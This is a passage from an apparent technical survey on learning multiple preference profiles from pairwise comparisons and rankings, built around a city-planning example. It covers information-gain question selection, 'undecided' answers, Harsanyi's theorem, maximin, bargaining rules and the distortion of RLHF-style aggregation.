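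How people read the alternatives may indicate whether they are undecided. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that people who went back and forth between two responses at least twice were more likely to disagree with others, and interpreted this as a sign of indecision. An "undecided" button measures indecision more directly, though some people will use it to avoid effort.

### What to collect

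The easiest improvement is to give each person a random code and store it with their answers, so that analysts can link a person's answers without knowing who they are. Many existing datasets can't support the checks described here. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that few preference datasets have several people judge the same item and keep each person's answers separate. PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people rate the same item. HelpSteer2 publishes combined scores without identifying who gave them.

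Linked answers are most useful when the questions overlap. Each city resident could compare P with R, R with Q and P with Q, which would separate Easton from Weston. Some residents should also answer one of these questions again. A repeat in the same session shows how noisy the answers are, and a repeat a few weeks later also shows whether priorities last. The city should mix the repeated question in with others, so residents are less likely to recall their earlier answer, and let at least some residents choose "undecided".

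Rankings are worth the extra effort if people's priorities may change from one question to the next, because a person probably ranks a short list with one set of priorities in mind. A few residents could rank six plans, which is enough plans for the theorem to cover two groups, while everyone else answers only pairs. Li and colleagues try to avoid this effort by adding computer-generated responses to each ranking and assuming that people would put them last. In their check, a trained scoring model placed more than 81% of these additions below the original responses. But the extra information still comes from assumed answers, and a city can ask its residents for real ones.

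## Choosing which comparison to ask next

Once the city has tested its three plans, it can ask residents about three pairs. After 20 tests there are 190 pairs, and residents will have patience for only a few. In each round, the algorithm of Dubey and colleagues runs one test and asks for one comparison between two outcomes from earlier tests, so it has to choose a question as often as it chooses a test.

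Many methods choose the next comparison crudely. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) reviews interactive optimisers and finds only two that use a statistical model to pick informative questions. The others pick at random, show a varied selection of options, or always ask about the current favourite. Always asking about the favourite is risky because, if the first few answers happen to favour cheap plans, later questions may compare only cheap plans and never include a clean plan that residents would like better.

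### Measuring what an answer reveals

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a question with two possible answers, one of which has probability $p$, it is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This is 1 bit when $p$ is 50%, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%. The information gain of a question about some unknown $\theta$ is the entropy of the answer $r$ now, minus the average entropy it would have for someone who knew $\theta$:

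$$I(r;\theta)=H[r]-\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H[r\mid\theta]\big].$$

The second term subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the weights were known. Suppose the model predicts an even split on two questions. In the first, the outcomes are equally good under every plausible set of weights, so knowing the weights would not help to predict the answer, and the gain is zero. In the second, half of the plausible sets give the first outcome a 95% chance and the other half give it 5%, so the gain is 1 − 0.29, or 0.71 bits. The best questions are those for which plausible sets of weights lead to confident but conflicting predictions, which is why *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) calls this approach Bayesian active learning by disagreement. Myers and colleagues compared it with an older rule that can favour pairs so similar that the person is unsure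 too. In one of their simulations, the older rule did worse than choosing questions at random.

Ozaki and colleagues use information gain to learn one set of weights. The best question is then often one whose two answers are about equally likely under the model. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) derives this for a simple case in which each person has an ideal point and prefers whichever item is closer to it. The most informative pair has its midpoint at the current best estimate of the ideal point, so either answer rules out about half of the possibilities.

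### Separating, refining and blending

With several profiles, the general rule is to ask the question with the largest information gain about all the shares and weights together. Dubey and colleagues start from this rule, then propose two narrower rules and a blend of the two.

The separating rule looks for questions that reveal which profile is behind the answer. If profile $k$ has share $\eta_k$ and prefers the first outcome with probability $p_k$, the rule's score is

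$$A_{\text{sep}}=H\Big(\sum_k\eta_k p_k\Big)-\sum_k\eta_k H(p_k).$$

For the city, let utility be the Chebyshev utility, which judges a plan by its worst weighted score, and let the noise scale $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$ be 2.1. Under the economy profile, P then has utility −1.4, R has −3.5 and Q has −5.6. The environment profile reverses this order. With shares of 0.6 and 0.4, the scores are:

| Question | Economy profile picks P | Environment profile picks P | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy given the profile | Information gain |
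|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P or Q | 0.977 | 0.023 | 0.974 | 0.157 | 0.82 bits |
| P or R | 0.841 | 0.159 | 0.987 | 0.631 | 0.36 bits |

The rule therefore selects the comparison between P and Q. The uncertainty about the profile before the answer is $H(0.6)$, or 0.97 bits, so one answer removes about 84% of it on average.

The refining rule selects questions that reveal the weights of one chosen profile. It uses the same formula as for a single person, assuming that the chosen profile will produce the answer. The blend is a weighted average of the two scores, $\lambda A_{\text{sep}}+(1-\lambda)A_{\text{ref}}$, where Dubey and colleagues tune $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, by validation.

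### What the separating rule leaves out

The separating rule has a flaw that follows from the fitted model. The model draws a new label for each comparison, so knowing which profile was behind this answer says nothing about which will be behind the next. What carries over to later questions is knowledge of the shares and weights. If $z$ is the label of this answer and $\theta$ stands for all the shares and weights, the total information in the answer splits exactly into two parts:

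$$I(r;\theta,z)=I(r;\theta)+I(r;z\mid\theta).$$

The first part is the general rule. The second part concerns only the label of the current answer, which the model discards before the next question.

If the city already knew the weights and shares exactly, it could learn nothing more about them from any answer, so the general rule would score every question zero. The separating rule would still give the question "P or Q" a score of 0.82 bits and would keep recommending it indefinitely.

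The separating rule still has some merit, because questions that separate the profiles also help to estimate how common each one is. If the weights are known and the economy profile's share is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7, a choice between P and Q yields 0.027 bits about the share, and a choice between P and R yields 0.014. The rule ranks these two questions correctly, although its score of 0.82 for the first is about 30 times what the city would learn. Questions that separate the profiles can also stop two of them from merging early on, when the model barely distinguishes them.

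Later, the rule can pick the wrong question. Suppose the answers so far have settled the shares and the environment profile, but leave two equally likely sets of weights for the economy profile, (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1). The two sets differ in how much delay matters. The city has also tested plan T, with scores (1, 8, 9, 4). Plan T is slightly cheaper than P and much slower.

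| Question | Separating rule | Refining rule for the economy profile | General rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| P or Q | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| P or T | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.034 |

Only the question about T reveals much about the missing weights. The refining rule selects it but overstates its value about threefold, because 40% of the answers will come from the environment profile and reveal nothing about the economy weights. The blend with $\lambda=0.4$ gives 0.30 to P or Q and 0.06 to P or T, so it selects the wrong question. It would select P or T only if $\lambda$ were below about 0.1. With a fixed $\lambda$, the problem gets worse as answers accumulate, because the refining score shrinks towards zero while the separating score does not, so the separating score increasingly determines the choice.

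The separating rule would make much more sense if labels persisted. With the persistence of $\rho=0.8$ used earlier, an answer in favour of P over Q raises the chance that the economy profile is behind the next answer from 60% to 91%. Asking about P and T then yields 0.079 bits about the economy weights instead of 0.034. The gain would be even greater if each resident had one permanent profile. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) covers a case like this, where a hidden variable links all of a user's preferences. That variable is a sensible target because learning about it helps predict the user's later answers.

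Dubey and colleagues describe the separating rule as a way to identify the active profile, but in their fitted model no profile stays active beyond one answer. Either the model should let a profile persist across answers, which would give the separating rule a clear purpose, or the general rule should choose the questions. Their experiments compare the three rules with random questions and with a rule for a single profile, but not with the general rule.

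### Aiming at the decision

Even the general rule can waste questions, because some weights don't affect the choice. If every plan has the same delay, learning how much residents mind delay won't help choose among them.

Giordani, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*, tested how much it matters what the questions are chosen to learn about. They studied Parkinson's disease, where a drug may reduce tremor but worsen memory. Clinicians compare pairs of outcomes described by 13 symptoms, and a model uses their answers to decide which of two drugs suits each patient. The researchers' rule picks the question with the largest information gain about the probability that one drug's outcome is preferable to the other's. A question whose answer is very uncertain still scores zero if the answer would not change this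 probability.

They compared their rule with one that targets the whole utility function, using the same model for both. When the drugs differed mildly, the loss from treatment choices after 80 comparisons was about a quarter as large with their rule as with the broader one. When the drugs differed strongly, their rule's error in the estimated probability was 14 times smaller. The two rules did equally well when the drugs hardly differed. The clinician was simulated and had a single utility function, so the experiment does not show how well the rule would work with several profiles.

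The idea carries over to them in principle. If the city ranks its plans by averaging the profiles' utilities, P beats Q and R whenever the economy profile's share is above 0.5. Once the answers put the share safely above 0.5, more questions about it cannot change the choice among these plans. They could still improve the choice of which plan to test next, so a good rule would have to count that benefit too.

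*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) narrows the target in another way, by having a robot decide before each question which features of its task still need clarifying. It assumes that people will attend to those features, so pairs that differ in them score higher on information gain. For the city, this would mean asking people to compare two options with different delays but the same emissions, provided it has tested such a pair.

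### Asking for rankings

A choice between two outcomes gives at most 1 bit of information, and usually much less. Bıyık's thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), treats this as an important limitation of comparisons and also studies best-of-several choices, full rankings, and answers on a scale. A ranking of six items has 720 possible results, so it can give up to 9.5 bits. Because a single profile produces the whole ranking, telling profiles apart helps even within one question. The first few places help to identify the profile, which helps to interpret the rest.

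Myers and colleagues, whose theorem on rankings appeared in the previous section, also choose which items to rank. They use the general rule, with the gain measured over all the shares and weights. An exact calculation would be slow, so they approximate it:

1. Draw 100 plausible sets of shares and weights from the posterior.
2. For a candidate list of six items, simulate one ranking from each set.
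3. Check how much more probable each simulated ranking is under the set that produced it than on average over all 100. The larger the difference, the more a real ranking would reveal.
4. Swap items in and out of the list to find one with a high score.

They tested this with people as well as in simulations. In one study, 24 people ranked videos of a simulated moon lander. Before each ranking, they received one of two instructions, to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible, and the method had no record of which. With chosen lists, 9 or 10 rankings were as useful as 15 with random lists. The two "profiles" in this study were the researchers' instructions, which are probably easier to tell apart than two sets of values. In a second study, pairs of people with different preferences ranked videos of a robot putting a banana on a shelf. Chosen lists reduced the number of rankings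 needed by only about 10%, perhaps because the task was easier and the model soon learned enough from random lists.

All of these rules are greedy, meaning that they choose each question as if it were the last and ignore whether it would make the next one more useful. Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable even for one profile. For some measures of value, greedy selection is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible result. Myers and colleagues point out that information gain has such a guarantee only if all the questions are fixed in advance. When later questions depend on earlier answers, greedy selection can do worse than the best sequence by an arbitrarily large factor. The known bad cases are contrived, and information gain generally works well in practice, but a high score for each question does not guarantee an efficient questionnaire.

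### Allowing "undecided"

So far, every question has required a choice. The previous section showed that an "undecided" button helps to distinguish indecision from disagreement. It can also speed up learning. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person who holds several priorities at once and cannot always resolve the conflict between them. Their model keeps the evidence for each side separate instead of subtracting one from the other. If $s^+$ is the weighted evidence for the first outcome and $s^-$ the weighted evidence for the second, then:

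- The person is indifferent if $s^++s^-$ is below a threshold, because nothing important is at stake.
- The person is conflicted if enough is at stake but $|s^+-s^-|$ is less than a set fraction of $s^++s^-$.
- Otherwise, the person prefers the side with more evidence.

Suppose a resident gives the four objectives equal weight, both thresholds are 0.25, and the city's scores are divided by 10. Between P and Q, the evidence is 0.15 on each side, so the resident is conflicted. Between P and P+, the version of P with slightly less delay, the total evidence is only 0.0025, so the resident is indifferent. A standard weighted-sum model gives each option a roughly 50% chance of being chosen in both cases.

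People do seem to experience this. Flanigan and Si examined 20 interviews in which people talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. In 18 of the interviews, people showed signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying that the choice was hard, and in 8 they did so on at least two of the three choices.

#### What forced choices distort

If undecided people must still choose, the damage depends on how they choose. Flanigan and Si simulated 40 people with random weights on five features and fitted a model that assumed no indecision. When undecided, these people tossed a coin, picked the candidate favoured by their most important feature that distinguished the two, or picked the candidate most like themselves.

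| How undecided people choose | Average loss from the learned weights | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow their top feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the candidate most like them | 2.6% | 39% |

The losses are percentages of the available range of utility. Typical decisions lost little, but some individual decisions could be bad. The weights were less accurate, with errors of 14% to 24% of the maximum. Following the top feature raised that feature's weight by 0.13 on average. Such errors matter if a council plans to debate the weights themselves.

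#### Why an undecided answer is informative

An "undecided" answer means the resident finds the two options nearly equal, so it limits the weights from both above and below. Suppose a resident gives delay and injury risk a weight of 0.1 each, and we don't yet know how the remaining 0.8 is split between cost and emissions. Without noise, a forced choice of P over Q shows only that the weight on cost is between 0.4 and 0.8. With an "undecided" button and the thresholds above, choosing P puts it between 0.5 and 0.8, and choosing "undecided" puts it between 0.3 and 0.5.

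In Flanigan and Si's simulations with moderate indecision, a model that used the undecided answers got the total error in the weights below 0.05 after about 25 questions. Forced choices still left an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even when people resolved their indecision exactly as the model assumed. Discarding the undecided answers was worse, with an error of 0.34, because it removes the close cases and biases the remaining answers. Letting people distinguish conflict from indifference barely changed the results, so a single "undecided" button would be enough.

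The advantage of the "undecided" button disappeared when the simulated people were undecided about nearly everything. It also depends on people using the button honestly, and Flanigan and Si warn that it may be smaller when questions are random. Dubey's model doesn't include an "undecided" answer, so adding the button would require a probability of that answer for each profile, with at least one threshold to estimate.

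#### Priorities that no single comparison shows

Some priorities concern the pattern of decisions over time. Flanigan and Si give the example of two people, two goods, and a separate decision about who gets each good. Someone who wants an equal division has no fixed answer to "who should get the first good?", because it depends on who gets the second. The reasons on each side cancel exactly, so the answers don't reflect the priority. If this person also has a very slight preference for a family member, the answers reflect only that preference. The learned rule then gives both goods to the relative, which is nearly the worst outcome by the person's own standards. Flanigan and Si prove that in such cases no number of pairwise comparisons can reveal the priority's weight, even if the analyst knows the priority exists.

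The city could easily have this problem. Residents may want the burden of roadworks and traffic to be shared fairly among districts over ten years, but they can't express that by comparing two plans for one district. The city could ask people to compare whole programmes of plans, or add an objective for how much burden a district already bears. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities directly and using these statements to interpret their comparisons.

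### When the questions depend on earlier answers

Choosing questions adaptively makes the early answers especially important, because they determine which questions come later. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) argue that moral preferences may violate three assumptions behind this practice: that people's preferences are stable, that the model has the right form, and that the answers are not too noisy. Part of their evidence comes from repeated choices about who should receive a kidney. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) studied such choices over ten sessions. On some repeated questions, people departed from their own usual answer 10% to 18% of the time. For many participants, the fitted weights varied significantly between sessions.

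Keswani and colleagues simulated each problem and compared information-gain questions with random ones:

- **Changing preferences.** When people switched to entirely new weights partway through, the information-gain rule recovered within about 20 comparisons if there were five features. With ten features, it did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse.
- **The wrong model.** When people followed if-then rules or used information that the model lacked, the advantage over random questions shrank as the mismatch grew.
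- **Noise in the answer.** When people had fixed weights but made random errors on close calls, the information-gain rule kept its advantage.
- **Noise in the preferences.** When people drew new weights around a central set for every comparison, the advantage disappeared at almost every noise level.

The last case closely resembles Dubey's model, except that Dubey's new weights come from a few profiles. Keswani and colleagues fitted only one set of weights, so they could not learn how the weights vary, and their test does not settle how well Dubey's rules work. But it does show that redrawing the weights can cancel the benefit of carefully chosen questions when the model treats the changes as noise around a single set.

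A simple precaution is to choose some of the questions at random, perhaps one in five. Early mistakes cannot influence the choice of these pairs, so analysts can use them to check whether the fitted profiles predict answers to questions that the selection rule would not have picked.

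## Choosing one option when the profiles disagree

Even if the questions go well, the city ends up with several sets of weights and can build only one plan. Dubey and colleagues rank the plans by averaging the profiles' utilities, and they use this average to choose the best plan and to decide which plan to test next. Averaging requires an assumption about how one person's gain compares with another's loss, and the choice between P and Q depends on that assumption.

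### Averaging utilities or averaging weights

The mixture-expected utility of an option is the average of the profiles' utilities for it, weighted by their shares:

$$U_{\text{mix}}(y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_k\,U(y,w_k).$$

For the city, let utility be the Chebyshev utility in its usual form, which judges a plan by its worst weighted score.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy profile (share 0.6) | −1.4 | −5.6 | −3.5 |
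| Environment profile (share 0.4) | −5.6 | −1.4 | −3.5 |
| Mixture-expected utility | −3.08 | −3.92 | −3.50 |
| One profile with the averaged weights | −2.72 | −3.68 | −2.30 |

Using the mixture, we choose P. If we instead take the shortcut of averaging the weights to get (0.46, 0.34, 0.1, 0.1) and applying the utility formula once, we choose R.

The two calculations differ because each real profile puts a weight of 0.7 on one objective, so R's score of 5 on that objective becomes a weighted score of 3.5. Averaging the profiles lowers the largest weight to 0.46, and R's worst weighted score drops to 2.3. With the Chebyshev utility, averaging the weights never rates an option lower than the mixture does, and it most overrates options that different profiles dislike for different reasons. Averaging raises R's utility by 1.20 points, P's by 0.36 and Q's by 0.24.

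No resident has the averaged weights, and both groups rank R second, so the mixture better describes what residents would get from each plan. Averaging can still make sense if a council treats the weights as public priorities to negotiate into one compromise, or if a person who swings between two profiles decides on reflection that the right weights lie in between. But these are reasons to adopt new priorities, and the council should state them openly.

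With weighted sums, averaging the profiles' burdens always gives the same result as averaging their weights first, because a weighted sum is linear in the weights. P's weighted burden is 3.0 under the economy profile and 6.6 under the environment profile, which averages to 4.44, and the averaged weights also give 4.44. A city that uses weighted sums and ranks plans by average utility therefore needs only one set of weights, the average of the profiles' weights.

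Separate profiles can then change the choice only by improving the estimates or by allowing the city to use a rule other than the average. They can improve the estimates because a single profile fitted to mixed answers generally does not recover the averaged weights. In the earlier example, such a fit put P ahead of R by about 0.4, while the true average gap is 0.56.

### Picking the next plan to test

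Expected improvement requires a single number for the best result so far, and mixture-expected utility provides one. Dubey and colleagues score an untested option $x$ by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(U_{\text{mix}}(f(x))-U_{\text{best}},\,0\big)\big],$$

where $f(x)$ is the option's unknown outcome vector, the average is over the Gaussian processes' predictions of it, and $U_{\text{best}}$ is the highest mixture-expected utility among the tested options. The method recalculates $U_{\text{best}}$ whenever the profiles change, so a resident's answer can put a different tested plan in the lead without any new test.

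Suppose the city has tested P, Q and R and is considering two more plans. One is like P, except that its cost score is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The other is like R, but its four scores are either all 4.5 or all 5.5, with equal probability.

| | Variant of P | Variant of R |
|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement with the mixture | 0.18 | 0 |
| Expected improvement with the averaged weights | 0 | 0.12 |

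With the mixture, the city tries to improve on P. A cost score of 1 would raise P's utility by 0.36, from −3.08 to −2.72, while the variant of R would reach at most −3.15, which is still below P. With the averaged weights, the city would instead run its next test in the other part of the front.

Dubey's rule reintroduces some of this error because it treats the estimated mean of each profile's weights as exact. Suppose that, after a few answers, a profile is equally likely to have weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1). The mean is (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), which gives R a utility of −2.0, although R's utility is −3.5 in either case. P gets −3.2 instead of −3.5. The rule therefore favours middling plans early in the search, when the weights are most uncertain. Averaging the utilities over several plausible sets of weights would remove the bias. This should also be practical, since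 Dubey and colleagues identify the Gaussian processes as the most computationally demanding part of the method.

The experiments also estimate the expected improvement from only 12 simulated outcomes. If an option has a 5% chance of beating the leader, there is a 54% chance that it won't do so in any of the 12, and its estimated improvement will then be zero.

### Whose utilities count for how much

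Doubling every utility under the environment profile doesn't change how residents with that profile rank the plans (Q, R, P), but the mixture-expected utilities become −5.32 for P, −4.48 for Q and −4.90 for R, so Q wins. The winner changes at a factor of 1.5, where all three plans tie. At that factor, each of the 40% of residents who lose from P loses 1.5 times as much as each of the 60% gains, so total losses equal total gains.

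The choice between P and Q therefore depends on whether the wrong plan harms an environment resident more than 1.5 times as much as it harms an economy resident. A council can debate that question, which no ranking of the plans can answer, and an analyst should report the 1.5 threshold along with the recommendation.

Dubey answers this question implicitly, by making every profile's weights sum to one and giving every profile the same response noise. Under the probit model, the chance of an answer depends only on the utility gap divided by the noise, so doubling both someone's utilities and their noise leaves those chances unchanged. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) therefore treats the noise as unknown and judges accuracy by the ratio of utility to noise. *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* (2019) instead fixes the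 noise and represents more erratic answers by shrinking the utility function. If a model gives everyone the same noise, people who answer more decisively appear to have larger utility gaps, and they count for more in the average.

Because weights sum to one, Dubey's model cannot double a profile's utilities, but how decisively residents answer can still affect the weights. Suppose the economy residents' noise is 20% above the level that the model assumes and the environment residents' noise is 25% below it. To match their answers about P, Q and R, the model must weight cost at 0.58 in the economy profile and emissions at 0.93 in the environment profile, instead of 0.7 in each. The mixture-expected utilities are then −3.69 for P, −3.55 for Q and −3.62 for R, so the recommendation switches to Q although nobody's priorities have changed.

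#### Just-noticeable differences

Assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy amounts to an old proposal for measuring welfare. A just-noticeable difference is the smallest difference a person can reliably detect, often defined as one they judge correctly 75% of the time. In the probit model this is a utility gap of about $0.95\sigma$, so using the same $\sigma$ for everyone makes one just-noticeable difference count equally for everyone. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, cite Francis Edgeworth's 1881 version, which counts the noticeable steps in pleasure between two states. They point out that a more sensitive person then gains more welfare from the same improvement in income. In the city, with $\sigma=1$, the gap of 4.2 between P and Q is 4.4 noticeable steps, and for a resident with half the noise it would be 8.8.

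The proposal has some appeal because a person usually answers more reliably when more is at stake. But differences in decisiveness between people also depend on attention, education and practice at reading charts. A resident with severe asthma who struggles with the emissions scale may answer erratically about a plan that matters enormously to them. Repeated questions would let the city estimate the noise separately for each group, so that careful answering no longer gave people extra influence. Comparisons between people would then depend on the rule that each person's weights sum to one. That rule seems fair because it gives everyone the same total weight to distribute, but its effect depends on how the analyst scaled the objectives.

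The same ambiguity affects the training of language models. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) object that standard methods assume all preferences are equally strong. Their method lets the sensitivity of answers to utility gaps vary between comparisons, and learns how widely it varies. They interpret high sensitivity as a strong preference, though low noise would produce the same choices. Noise can also change the result when everyone has the same amount. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, doubling everyone's noise changes which of three responses comes first under a single fitted utility, but not the ranking by average utility.

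### Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities

The best-known argument for ranking options by a sum of utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns lotteries, which are options with uncertain outcomes. Greaves (2017), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, states its three conditions. The first two are that each person's ranking of lotteries follows expected utility theory and that the overall ranking does too. The third, the ex ante Pareto principle, is that if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for someone. If all three hold, the overall ranking follows a sum of individual utilities on suitably chosen scales.

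Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that uses little mathematics. Suppose Ann would benefit from a bus route and Bob from a cycle lane. Let $V$ be the overall utility, with $V=0$ if the city builds neither.

1. Compare two coin tosses. In one, heads brings both projects and tails brings neither. In the other, heads brings only the bus route and tails only the cycle lane.
2. Ann has a 50% chance of her project in both tosses, and so does Bob. The tosses are equally good for each of them, so by the Pareto principle they are equally good overall.
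3. The overall ranking follows expected utility, so $\tfrac12 V(\text{both})=\tfrac12 V(\text{bus route})+\tfrac12 V(\text{cycle lane})$. The value of both projects is therefore the sum of their separate values.
4. When a choice affects only Ann, the overall ranking must agree with hers. The value of the bus route is therefore her own utility for it times some positive weight, and likewise for Bob.

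#### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem supports adding utilities but doesn't determine the weights in step 4. Greaves accepts this criticism, because each person's utility scale comes only from that person's ranking and so gives no way to compare people. The city satisfies Harsanyi's conditions whether it multiplies the environment residents' utilities by 1, 1.5 or 2, so the theorem doesn't determine whether it should choose P or Q. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, by which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. To apply it, the city would have to know when two residents are equally well off, which it can't learn from comparisons of plans.

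Harsanyi's utilities also differ from Dubey's because they represent how people rank lotteries, whereas Dubey's come from choices between outcomes that are certain. For the city, the Chebyshev utility places R exactly halfway between P and Q under both profiles. If these were Harsanyi's utilities, every resident would be indifferent between R and a coin toss between P and Q, and R could at best tie for first place, whatever the weights.

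Many people would probably prefer the certainty of R. If each group's favourite plan is worth 1 and its least favourite 0, and all residents count equally, P scores 0.6 and Q scores 0.4. If both groups think R is as good as a 70% chance of their favourite plan and a 30% chance of their least favourite, R scores 0.7 and wins. The city could find out how much residents value R by asking them to compare lotteries, as *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* does with a simulated person.

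#### Objections to the theorem

Some critics reject Harsanyi's conditions. In the first coin toss above, Ann and Bob always end up equal, while in the second, one of them always gets nothing. Someone who values equality for its own sake can therefore prefer the first toss, although each person's chances are the same in both. A similar objection is that tossing a coin between P and Q may be fairer than imposing P, because the toss gives both groups a chance. The mixture-expected utility of that toss is −3.5, so Dubey's rule would still select P.

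Amartya Sen accepted the sum for the sake of argument but questioned whether it measures total well-being, since utilities derived from lotteries may not be proportional to well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with utility equal to the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 and another with none have about 3.2, although both pairs have 10 units in total. The theorem would then support giving priority to the worse off, a view known as prioritarianism.

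Greaves replies that this complaint is only about words, because "well-being" never had a precise unit, and that Harsanyi was free to make the term precise. Asking whether one box is twice the size of another raises the same problem if "size" could mean height or volume. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, considers other replies to Sen. He credits one with noticing a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he does not think it settles the dispute.

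The theorem links attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality, whoever is right about the word. If residents dislike gambling between P and Q, summing their utilities gives the city a reason to compromise on R.

### Falling short of the average

Even if a city aims to maximize average utility, a method that learns from comparisons may not achieve the maximum. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible shortfall for methods that train language models on people's choices between responses. In their model, utilities run from 0 to 1, and a person prefers response $x$ to response $y$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta(u(x)-u(y))})$, where the sensitivity $\beta$ is the same for everyone. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst possible population and with unlimited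 data. A distortion of 2 means that the method may achieve only half the average utility that was possible.

If each person answers only one question, some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose $\beta=5$ and 20% of people get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from every other response. The remaining 80% get 0 from A and 0.1 from each of the others. Every pair then splits almost exactly 50–50, so the answers don't distinguish A from the rest, even though its average utility is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08. This happens because the answer curve flattens out as preferences get stronger. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves their answers only about four times as far from an even split.

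Gölz and colleagues prove that, when there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

| Sensitivity $\beta$ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Unavoidable distortion | Upper limit for a single fitted utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
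| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The last column applies to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method, if there is no limit on how much training may change the model. This method fits one utility to all the answers and trains the model to score well on it. The fitted utility ranks responses by Borda count. When $\beta$ is large, the method's distortion is at least about $\beta$, twice the unavoidable amount.

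In practice, developers keep the trained model close to the original, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with $\beta$. This happens because the comparisons don't match the responses that the model can give. If most comparisons involve a response that the original model almost never produces, the fitted utility can be inaccurate for the two responses that training has to choose between.

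An alternative called Nash learning looks for a set of probabilities over responses that no other permitted set beats on average in comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the unavoidable minimum, with or without the limit on how far training may change the model.

A method that infers value profiles has an advantage here because, if the answers determine the profiles, it can calculate the average utility directly instead of inferring it from which options win more often. But the definition of distortion assumes a common $\beta$, and therefore a common scale for everyone's utilities. The table shows how much a method can lose even under that assumption.

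### Protecting the worst-off profile

Maximin ranks each option by its lowest utility under any profile. For the city, those utilities are −5.6 for P, −5.6 for Q and −3.5 for R, so R ranks first. John Rawls argued that people who didn't know which place in society they would occupy would choose this way. Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment, in which an observer has an equal chance of being anyone, but assumed that the observer would maximise expected utility. Under that assumption, someone with a 60% chance of having the economy profile would choose P.

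Maximin chooses R, which avoids giving environment residents P's utility of −5.6 but gives each economy resident 2.1 points less than P would. It also ignores the shares, so errors in estimating them don't affect the choice. But the city would still choose R if only 1% of residents had the environment profile, and a profile that the method inferred from careless clicks would have as much influence as one that represents half the city. Before using maximin, the city would have to check which profiles reflect real residents' values.

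Maximin also requires the city to compare people's utility levels, while an average requires it to compare only their gains and losses. Adding 3 points to every utility under the environment profile leaves the gaps the same, so no predicted answer changes and the mixture still ranks P first. But the lowest utilities become −2.6 for P, −5.6 for Q and −3.5 for R, so maximin now picks P as well.

Shirali and colleagues generalise this point by looking for rules that rank the options the same way whatever the added constants are, since comparisons never reveal them. Under mild conditions, only weighted averages of people's utilities qualify. This excludes maximin and Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities. Shirali and colleagues favour weighting everyone equally because unequal weights would need a strong justification. Their proof covers only what comparisons alone can support, so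 a city with other evidence about who is badly off, such as health records, could still use maximin.

Prioritarian rules lie between the average and maximin. Suppose a resident's well-being is 10 plus the utility in the table. Adding up the logarithms of well-being gives the worse off some priority and still favours P, by 1.884 to 1.872. Adding up −1 divided by well-being gives them more priority and favours R.

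### Bargaining between profiles

Bargaining rules avoid comparing utilities between people. Binois and colleagues applied one such rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, with objectives as the bargainers, but it can also treat the profiles as the bargainers. Suppose that without an agreement the city keeps its present streets, with scores (8, 8, 4, 4) and a utility of −5.6 under both profiles. P then gives the economy profile all of its possible gain of 4.2 and the environment profile no gain, and Q does the reverse. R gives each profile half of its possible gain, so the rule picks R. Doubling one profile's utilities or adding a constant to them does not change these proportions.

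The result depends on the fallback. Suppose the present streets are already fairly cheap, with scores (4, 8, 4, 4). Their utility under the economy profile is −2.8, so economy residents would lose from both Q and R. Only P leaves neither group worse off than now. A group that benefits from the present arrangement can therefore block a compromise, however it gained that advantage. Bargaining suits parties who are entitled to walk away, such as firms planning a joint product, but it is harder to defend when one group's fallback is the injustice that the decision should correct.

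### One option for each group or situation

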